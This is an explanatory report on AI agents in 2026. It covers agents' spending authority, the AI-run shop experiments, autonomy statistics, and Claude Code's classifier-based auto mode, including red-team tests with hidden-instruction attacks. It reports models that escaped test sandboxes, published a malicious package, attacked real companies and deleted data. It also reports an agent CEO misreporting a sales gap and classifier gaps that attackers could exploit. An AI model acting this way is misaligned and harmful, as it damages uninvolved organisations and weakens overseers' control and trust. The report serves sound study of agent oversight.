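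Internal accountability also doesn't determine who is legally liable. If the agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer will probably complain to the shop. Whether the shop can recover its losses from the company that built the agent or the one that trained the model depends on its contracts and on how courts apply existing law. A bank may be able to negotiate those contracts, while a small shop on a standard subscription usually has to accept the supplier's terms.

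## Which agents can spend money, and how much do they spend?

Millions of people now have an agent that can make purchases, but the measurable spending by agents is very small. On x402, the payment system with the best public records, payments that appear to come from agents total about $2 million over 16 months, by the higher of two estimates. There seems to be no public count of what agents buy with ordinary bank cards. Agents may well run up much larger computing bills, which payment statistics leave out.

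### Four degrees of spending authority

An agent can take part in a purchase to four different degrees:

1. **Suggesting.** The agent recommends a kettle, and a person goes to the shop's website and buys it.
2. **Filling a basket.** The agent picks the kettle and enters the delivery address, then waits for a person to confirm the payment.
3. **Buying within limits.** A person tells the agent to buy any kettle under £40 by Friday, and the agent pays without asking again.
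4. **Managing a budget.** The agent gets £5,000 to run a kitchen shop and decides for itself what to buy.

Suggesting a purchase needs only access level 1. If an agent fills a basket but stops at the payment page, its level depends on whether it has a means of paying. If it does, and stops only because it has been instructed to wait, it is already at level 3, and hostile text on a web page might cause it to complete the purchase. Personal agents such as Muse and Dots can buy things through the accounts a user connects.

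### How an agent's payment gets approved

In an ordinary online purchase, the shop's payment provider sends the card details and the amount to a network such as Visa, which forwards them to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. If an agent types in Maria's saved card number, the bank receives much the same message as if she had typed it herself, and it can't tell what she asked the agent to buy.

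Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay use a technique that phone wallets already use. The network replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only under set conditions, such as for payments by one particular agent. The cardholder can cancel the token without replacing the card.

A token can show which agent is paying, but the shop may also want proof that Maria agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study of agent payments by the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, lists AP2 among four emerging standards. Another, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, connects an AI assistant to shops so that a user can complete a purchase inside a conversation.

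#### A coffee grinder for no more than £120

Suppose Maria wants a particular coffee grinder and will pay up to £120 including delivery, as long as the agent orders it by 20 December. In simplified form, a purchase with a mandate and a card token could go like this:

1. Maria's phone shows her the terms, which are one grinder of that model, £120 at most, valid until the end of 20 December. She approves them with her fingerprint and the phone adds a digital signature. If anyone later changes £120 to £1,200, the signature no longer matches.
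2. On 8 December the cheapest grinder costs £135. The agent can't buy it, so it keeps checking.
3. On 14 December a shop offers one for £112 plus £5 delivery. The agent sends the shop the mandate and the token.
4. The shop's payment provider checks the signature, the model, the date and the total of £117, and makes sure nobody has used the mandate before. Maria's bank then checks the token and approves the payment.
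5. The provider marks the mandate as used. A second order would fail, even if the agent forgot that it had already bought a grinder.

If no shop had dropped its price below £120 in time, the mandate would have expired with nothing spent. Maria can lose at most £120, whereas the refund agent in the previous section could pay out £1 million. These checks don't establish that the shop is honest or that the grinder is any good, and a shop that can read the cap has a reason to charge exactly £120. As with other permissions, the cap works only if software outside the model enforces it.

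### What became of Instant Checkout

OpenAI's Instant Checkout, the best-known attempt to sell things inside a chatbot, launched in September 2025 and lasted about six months. According to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026), ChatGPT users could ask for a product, confirm the delivery details and pay the merchant without leaving the app, while the merchant handled delivery and returns.

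In March 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI was scaling back the feature, and the company later confirmed that it was ending. In a statement quoted by The Keyword, OpenAI said that the first version had not been flexible enough, and that merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products. According to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, purchases moved to merchants' apps within ChatGPT or back to their websites. When people buy on a merchant's website, ChatGPT only refers them there, as a search engine would.

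*OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*, an article on EcomCrew, a website for online sellers, says that only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants went live with the checkout and that OpenAI never built a system for collecting state sales taxes. EcomCrew takes the missing tax system as a sign that sales were low, but it could equally have caused the low sales, since a shop that owes tax in dozens of states could hardly rely on a checkout that didn't collect it.

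The failure of Instant Checkout is only weak evidence that people don't want agents to spend their money, because users confirmed every purchase themselves and most would not have found their usual shops there.

### Shop visits, plans and completed purchases

Most published figures on AI and shopping describe people who buy things themselves after a chatbot has advised them. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US shopping sites from AI services rose 91% from the previous year's Cyber Monday. Adobe counted people who clicked on a link. These visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, but the chatbot didn't necessarily persuade anyone, since someone who has just asked for a comparison of kettles is probably closer to buying one than someone who clicked on a link in a social media post.

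Growth in these visits has also slowed. They rose 1,373% over two years, which implies growth of about 670% in the first year and 91% in the second.

Surveys of shoppers' plans are even weaker evidence of how many purchases agents make. EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a finding that 69% of US consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping. The most common planned uses were finding deals, comparing prices and summarising promotions, and in all three a person still does the buying.

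Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that people had adopted AI for shopping but not yet for paying (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026). *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports much the same from the company's October earnings call, although agent payments between businesses showed promise. Visa is well placed to notice agent purchases and has an interest in announcing large numbers of them, so its modest account is credible. By October it had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months (PYMNTS, *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce*, 2026), but a partner can be ready to take payments long before many customers make any.

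Visa probably misses some agent purchases, because when an agent uses a saved card in a logged-in browser, the purchase looks like the user's own. Some of the shopping requests to Perplexity's Comet may have led to such purchases.

### How much x402 traffic is genuine trade?

Much better records exist for x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed so that software could pay for data and services. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which engineers reserved in the 1990s for a payment system that never came into use.

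Suppose an agent requests a weather forecast that costs two cents. The server replies with code 402 and the price. The agent's software repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain, and the server sends the forecast. Hodge points out that no person approves the payment. Unless the owner adds other controls, the only limit on spending is the amount in the agent's wallet.

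Card payments are a poor fit for the small sums sent through x402. Visa and the data firm Artemis counted 109.6 million x402 transactions worth $15.0 million between May 2025 and April 2026, after removing test payments and wash trading, in which people pay themselves to make a system look busy. That averages about 14 cents per transaction, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. A fixed card fee of 30 cents would be more than twice the 14-cent average.

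Hodge started with all $52.7 million that known facilitators settled between May 2025 and early September 2026. He removed payments from an address to itself, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sales by anyone with fewer than ten distinct buyers. That left $25.6 million, about half. Four Pillars, a blockchain research firm, reports a comparable result from Artemis's filter, which classed 64% of transactions as artificial between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the day with the highest share. Artemis keeps the details of its method secret to prevent evasion, so outsiders can't check it.

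Genuine trade on x402 does not always involve an agent, because a simple script that buys the same data every hour leaves the same record as an agent would. Hodge used two tests to estimate the agents' share. The generous test counts a payer as an agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. The strict test also requires the pattern to last for months, and the payer to have either paid more than one seller or joined a public register of agents. Agents accounted for 0.6% of the screened trade under the strict test and 7.5% under the generous one. Those shares are worth roughly $150,000 and $1.9 million, and US online shoppers spent the larger amount in under seven seconds at the peak of Cyber Monday.

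The true figure could be higher than either estimate because both tests exclude agents that always buy from one seller at one price, as Hodge acknowledges. They also exclude agents that make large payments. But Hodge puts agents' spending at only about $5,000–11,000 a month in 2026. Over 16 months that would be $80,000–176,000, which is much closer to the strict estimate.

### Models in charge of a shop

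A few experiments have tested the fourth degree of authority, or something close to it. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could research products online, but its email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler and restocked the fridge.

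Claudius lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It lost the most on metal cubes, which employees had requested as a joke, by selling them for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into offering discount codes. When one pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discounts, then offered them again within days.

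Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better records of item costs, and a web browser. A second agent acted as chief executive and a third made branded clothing. The business grew to four machines in three cities, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gives much of the credit to a procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and in one message it understated the shop's remaining gap to its sales target by $63.55.

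Claudius could not pay suppliers even in the second phase, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a person before every purchase. It therefore had only the second degree of authority over buying stock. But it could still lose a lot of money because it controlled prices, and selling a $50 cube for $30 costs the shop as much as spending $20. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock.

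Andon Labs has since given agents more money and more ways to spend it. Fortune (2026) reports that in the company's shops and cafés, a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries. It also reports that one agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects press reports on Andon Market, where a Claude-based agent called Luna received a corporate credit card and $100,000. By September, $60,000 was left, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

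The Stockholm café that Andon Labs opened in April 2026 has also struggled. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, writes that its agent, Mona, spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget in about a month and took $5,700 in sales. Some of the money went on setting up, and Mona arranged the electricity, permits and suppliers competently. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suspected that Mona reordered items because its earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could see. By November the café was still making fewer than ten sales on most days, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*.

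These results don't show how well a model would run a normal business, because nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager, and plenty of new cafés lose money in their first month. It is also unclear how much Luna decides alone. Andon's co-founder describes a business with no human decision-makers, but a reporter who visited the shop wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. More evidence may come from Pion, a platform that Andon Labs opened to a waiting list in September. It gives agents access to banking, email and phones so that other people can hand their businesses over to them.

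### Trading and computing bills

An agent with a key to a trading account can also commit money at its own discretion, but its trading volume overstates how much money it controls. If an agent with $1,000 buys and sells the full amount 50 times, it generates $100,000 in trades. At a fee of 0.1% per trade, it pays about $100, and it never has more than roughly $1,000 to lose. The agent's control also depends on the type of key, since many exchanges issue keys that allow trades but not withdrawals. There is no good count of trading agents, and even Anthropic can't tell how many of the trades that Claude requests go through.

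Many coding agents can spend money without a payment tool. If a developer's computer has a saved login for a cloud provider, an agent with a shell may be able to rent a server with one command. The provider adds the cost to the company's monthly bill, so the card network records only the usual monthly payment. If an agent starts eight servers at $4 an hour each to run a test at 6 p.m. on Friday, and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, the 63 hours cost $2,016. That is more than the loss from any single mistake that Anthropic described at Claudius's shop.

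An agent also spends money on the tokens it uses. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, summarises a paper that found agentic coding tasks use 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting or reasoning about code. Most of these are input tokens, which are usually cheaper than output tokens, so the bill rises by less than a thousandfold. Someone who pays by the token and tells an agent to fix a bug lets the agent decide how many attempts to make, and so how much to spend. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

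These sums are probably far larger than anything agents spend through x402. Claude Code alone had annualized revenue of $14 billion in June. People chose to start most of that work, and many paid a fixed subscription, so only part of the money counts as spending at an agent's discretion. But even one ten-thousandth of it would be $1.4 million a year, about the same as Hodge's generous estimate for x402.

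### Why permission to pay lags behind

Permission to pay without asking is much rarer than permission to edit files or run commands, partly because confirming a purchase takes so little effort. A coding agent may run a hundred commands to fix one bug, and a developer who approved each of them would lose much of the benefit. Maria only has to confirm a kettle purchase once, so skipping that step would save her a few seconds and risk a £40 mistake. If this explanation is right, agents should first be allowed to pay without asking where payments are too small or too frequent for anyone to confirm. Visa's more hopeful remarks about payments between businesses fit that pattern, but they are weak evidence.

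Purchases also require more parties to cooperate. A developer can give an agent a shell on her computer without asking anyone outside her company, but a payment can fail if the shop, the payment provider or the bank mistakes the agent for a fraudster. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026), Visa's Pavan HS says agents raise questions for merchants about identity, payment credentials, fraud controls and after-sales service.

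Bad payments are also harder to undo than bad code, because Maria can discard a faulty edit herself but needs a shop or bank to agree to return a payment. Visa notes that the rules for disputed card payments are designed for cases where a person placed one clear order, and that there is no settled way to reverse payments that have passed through a chain of agents.

None of this limits spending on computing, because the company has already agreed to pay the cloud provider's bill and the agent often uses the developer's login. A firm that requires an employee to approve a £40 purchase may therefore let a coding agent rent servers all weekend without approval.

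## How much are agents allowed to do without asking?

Agents can increasingly act without a person approving each step. In early 2026, people were involved in at most 73% of the tool calls that agents made through Anthropic's API. Claude Code then asked the user for permission before each action by default, but since late September its default has been to let a second AI model make most of those decisions. Companies publish much less about how freely their other agents act.

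### Access and freedom

The access levels don't cover whether an agent needs approval. An agent's freedom is how much it can do before a person has to agree. A coding agent that holds the key to Maria's live shop but must ask before every command has a lot of access and little freedom. Her colleague's agent has little access but a lot of freedom, because it runs all night on an isolated copy of the code, without any keys and without having to ask.

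How much an agent is allowed to do without asking is harder to measure than what it can access, because a user can change it in the middle of a task. After the agent's twentieth request for approval, for example, a user may switch it to auto-approve with a couple of keystrokes. A single approval can also cover anything from one command to a plan that takes the agent all afternoon.

### Who was watching a million tool calls

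The best public evidence on agents' freedom comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through the company's API. A Claude model read each call, along with the instructions and conversation that led to it, and classified it. The main results were:

- 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
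- 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.
- Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

The true share with a person in the loop is probably below 73%. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified no person as involved, but that it sometimes identified a person where there was none. For example, an agent that screens customers' messages for abuse reads text written by people who aren't supervising it. "In the loop in some way" is also a much looser standard than approving each action.

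People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The risk scale ran from mistakes with no consequences to mistakes that could cause substantial harm, and the autonomy scale ran from following explicit instructions to operating independently. Anthropic set no detailed criteria for the scores in between, so they are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores, and few groups scored high on both. Releasing bug fixes to live web applications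 averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7.

The sample mixes tests with real use, so an average can hide the cases that matter most. If 95 trades in a group of 100 are tests with pretend money, the five real ones will barely affect the group's risk score. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an action later. Its privacy rules exclude any task that only a few customers perform, so an unusual deployment with a lot of power could be missing altogether.

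### What 0.8% adds up to

A typical Claude Code session contains about 40 actions, so 2.5 million sessions would be enough to produce 100 million actions. At a rate of 0.8%, 800,000 of those actions would be irreversible. If one in a thousand of these were a mistake, there would be 800 mistakes that nobody could undo.

The study does not report what share of the irreversible actions had a person involved. If it was 73%, as for all calls, then 216,000 of the 800,000 had nobody involved. The true number could be lower, because companies probably guard irreversible actions more carefully than others, or higher, because the classifier tends to overcount human involvement.

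Counting tool calls rather than tasks also makes irreversible work look rarer than it is. Suppose a coding agent completes one task in 196 reversible calls, and a customer-service agent completes another in four, the last of which pays a refund. Only one of the 200 calls (0.5%) is irreversible, but half of the tasks include an irreversible call. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work with long strings of calls, such as repeated file edits. If none of the software calls in that sample were irreversible, about 1.6% of the other calls would be.

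Whether an action can be reversed doesn't determine how harmful it is. A polite reply to a customer can't be unsent, but it does no harm. A deleted database may count as reversible because a backup exists, even if restoring it takes the company offline for a day.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, so it can see how supervision changes as users gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

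The auto-approve figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Users that active are unusual, and most people may never become as comfortable with the tool.

Most turns are also short, so people rarely leave an agent working alone for long. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the months Anthropic studied, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell slightly. With about four turns per session, roughly one session in 250 would include a turn that long.

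This growth was steady, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. The company concludes that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That is plausible, though people also take time to learn what a new model can do, which would smooth out any jump. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

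Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), while 11% were to get approval before acting.

### Are people watching or clicking through?

Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise agents no less than new users do, but in a different way. A new user who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, because refusing a command has the same effect. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong.

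The same figures could also mean that people have stopped checking. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which give them more to correct in each turn, so they could interrupt more often even if they paid less attention. Anthropic accepts that harder tasks may explain part of the increase. The five most common reasons for interrupting don't include dangerous actions. In 32% of cases people wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

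Later data suggest that people check the direction of the work more carefully than individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them but only 3% of requests for permission to act. A perfectly attentive user would also reject only 3% of requests if only 3% were bad, so the low rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Testing whether they notice bad requests would require showing them requests known to be bad.

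### From asking a person to asking a classifier

By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file edit and shell command, a setting now known as Manual mode. In auto mode, a second AI model called a classifier reviews actions instead. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and all Claude Code users could choose it by July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen something else.

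Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, explains how auto mode handles an action. Slightly simplified, it works like this:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a question.
2. If no rule settles the matter, reading files and editing them inside the project folder generally go ahead without review.
3. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but usually not what those calls returned, so hostile text on a web page can't address it directly.
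4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude learns why and can look for another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

By default, the classifier blocks releases to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and merging a pull request that no person has approved. But it allows an agent to upload code directly to the main copy of the repository it is working in. If Maria's shop automatically publishes whatever reaches the main copy, an agent's bug fix could go live without anyone's approval, unless the repository has its own protection.

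Users can also set limits in conversation. If Maria writes "don't push", the classifier will block uploads even where its standard rules would allow them. The classifier rereads the conversation each time to find such limits, so this one can be lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops her message. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

#### Who stayed with manual approval

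At first, auto mode remained optional for customers on the Enterprise plan and for those using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change. These customers include many of the large organisations where an agent could do the most damage to systems.

The exception lasted about six weeks. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) show that interactive sessions on outside cloud services moved to auto mode on 25 September, and that auto mode was the default on every plan and provider from 28 September. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), rechecked against the product on 12 November, lists the same default except for organisations with a special configuration for US health-privacy law and for unattended sessions. Unattended sessions start in Manual mode, where Claude Code denies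 any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

The change is also spreading beyond programmers. On 22 October Anthropic announced that, from the following week, new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use auto mode by default.

### The case for the change

Anthropic argues that the old default protected people much less than it appeared to. By June, half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python. An agent that can run any Python program can do almost anything a shell can, so these rules removed most of the protection. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

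The company then tested whether people notice danger when they are asked. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did no damage. Auto mode reviewed the same commands, with these results:

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked |
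|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Auto mode allowed | 110 | 6 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have caught only six more commands than auto mode alone. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than most developers because they worked in an environment built for the study. Someone whose own customer database was at risk might have read the request more carefully. But auto mode's classifier missed 116 dangerous commands and the testers missed 910, so ordinary users could be several times more attentive than the testers and still miss more than the classifier. At those rates, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before more of them got through than under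 the testers' review.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs overall. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at about seven sessions in 10,000 compared with six. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

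That problem also affects Anthropic's finding that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests, because the developers who adopted it early may already have been the busiest.

#### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of those attacks, and the classifier caught about half of the ones in that group that it had previously missed, which suggests that it hadn't simply learned the examples.

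Trajectory Labs tested agents against instructions hidden in web pages and other material they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Forty-two of the 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex's Auto-review mode.

The Claude result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off. That is about two in 2,160 attempts, if Trajectory Labs ran the full set on all three models. Almost all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The comparison with OpenAI may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

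### The case against

Willison, the programmer who described Claude's first computer-use feature in 2024, objected to auto mode as soon as it appeared. He argued that an AI check can give different answers to the same question. A sandbox set to block all network connections does so every time, however persuasive the request. He also pointed out that auto mode let agents install the outside packages a project lists, even though an attacker may have tampered with one of them.

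In August, Willison (2026) discussed tests in which auto mode let malicious code run and then blocked Claude from stopping that code. Willison concluded that unattended agents should run in a sandbox.

Anthropic partly agrees. When auto mode launched in March, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. But its engineers also say that someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the wider computer breaks the isolation. For example, an agent without access to Maria's live shop couldn't publish the fix.

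The two sides are mostly comparing auto mode with different things. Anthropic has good evidence that it works better than a tired person clicking "yes". Willison claims that a sandbox is better than both, and Anthropic's tests don't contradict this. For work inside a copy of the code, the sandbox seems the better choice. On a live system, a sandbox must be looser to let the agent do its job, so it gives less protection, and the choice is again between a person and a classifier.

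A gap in the classifier also exists for everyone who uses it, whereas if one tired developer approves a bad command, another may still catch it. An attacker who finds the gap can exploit it repeatedly. The classifier may also share weaknesses with the agent it reviews, since both are usually Claude models.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, according to Anthropic's documentation, though Anthropic's February study called Claude's clarifying questions an important form of oversight. There are no published figures on how much less often Claude asks in auto mode, or on whether users interrupt more to compensate.

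### Bigger tasks and several agents at once

Approving every step becomes harder when people give agents larger tasks, as many Codex users had begun to do by May 2026. Johnston and colleagues found that the opening message of a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. Users seem to hand over a large task and then correct the result, which means that much of their supervision comes after the agent has acted.

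Running several agents at once makes the problem worse. If one agent asks for permission every two minutes, a person can do other things between requests, but five such agents together ask an average of once every 24 seconds.

In the week before 11 June, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users outside OpenAI never ran two Codex agents at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's workers, only 10.7% kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran at least five at once at some point in the week. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate conversations and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

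Running time is similarly uneven. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee ran Codex for a total of 2.5 hours. Daily running time for the heaviest 1% of employees had grown by nearly 88% since early April. Outside OpenAI, it grew by about 25% for the heaviest 1% of organisational users and 50% for the heaviest 1% of individual users, from much lower levels.

These figures don't directly measure how much agents may do without asking. Someone can watch an agent closely for 2.5 hours, and the study doesn't report how often Codex asked for approval. But the heaviest users at OpenAI run about 71 hours of agent work a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock. No one could approve every step of that, so if people elsewhere start to work as OpenAI's staff do, rules or classifiers will have to handle most approvals.

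### What companies disclose about other agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the widest comparison between products, examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It rated their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the user only observes. An agent can have a high autonomy level and a low access level, or the reverse.

Chat products mostly operated at levels 1 to 3, because they finished a set of actions and then waited for the user's next message. Browser agents operated at levels 4 and 5 and gave users few chances to intervene partway through a task. Business agents were at level 1 or 2 while an employee set them up in detail, but often ran at levels 3 to 5 once in use. Six of the 30 products could start work when an email arrived or a record changed, and carry out the task with no person involved.

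For an agent like that, a person may give the important approval weeks before the agent acts. If Maria sets up an agent in March to answer every complaint, she has in effect approved a refund in June to a customer she has never heard of. She can still stop the agent if the product lets her. The index found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but none for four that could act on their own. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

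Companies said little about whether this freedom was safe. Of 240 entries on safety and social impact, 135 were blank because the researchers found no public information. They found no results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the project's website, AI Agent Index.

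A blank entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing. The researchers used public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour. They asked every company for corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The ratings also go out of date quickly. The index found that command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Claude Code did so by default at the time, but nine months later new users had to turn confirmation on themselves.

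## Where are the deployments with the gravest possible consequences?

The deployments that could do the most damage are probably inside AI companies, where agents now do much of the work of building new models. Other high-stakes deployments are in software security, finance, health care and the armed forces. These deployments barely show up in figures on users, tokens and revenue.

### Six test runs out of 141,000

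In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of about 141,000 cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached real systems. An OpenAI model had recently escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

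The tests asked Claude to break into a practice computer and retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The harm varied a lot, as Anthropic described in a September assessment:

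- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model got into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.

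These tests were supposed to be at access level 2, with Claude working on an isolated machine, but the open connection accidentally raised them to level 3. Even a careful inventory of each agent's intended access would not have counted them at that level.

Anthropic discovered a fourth incident in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no others as severe. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right, but the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which now review many customers' agents, would have blocked only two of the three July incidents.

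### Agents inside AI companies

The average Codex share among OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff rose from roughly 20% to 75% within a month in spring 2026. Their habits probably changed even faster than that, because Johnston and colleagues measured each share over the previous 28 days. The 75% figure therefore covers almost the whole month, so most of the change must have come near its start. By June, almost every department was above 90%.

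Agents that help with research at OpenAI matter more than those that help with legal work there. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June as in the previous November, but an agent that drafts contracts at OpenAI is not obviously more dangerous than one that does so at a law firm.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

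#### What "90% of the code" measures

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Anthropic's stock-market filing. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

The first figure is a share of code, which people easily mistake for a share of engineers or of decisions. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) traces one such mistake to an earlier figure, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. A widely shared post misreported this as 80% of engineers having "moved to agents".

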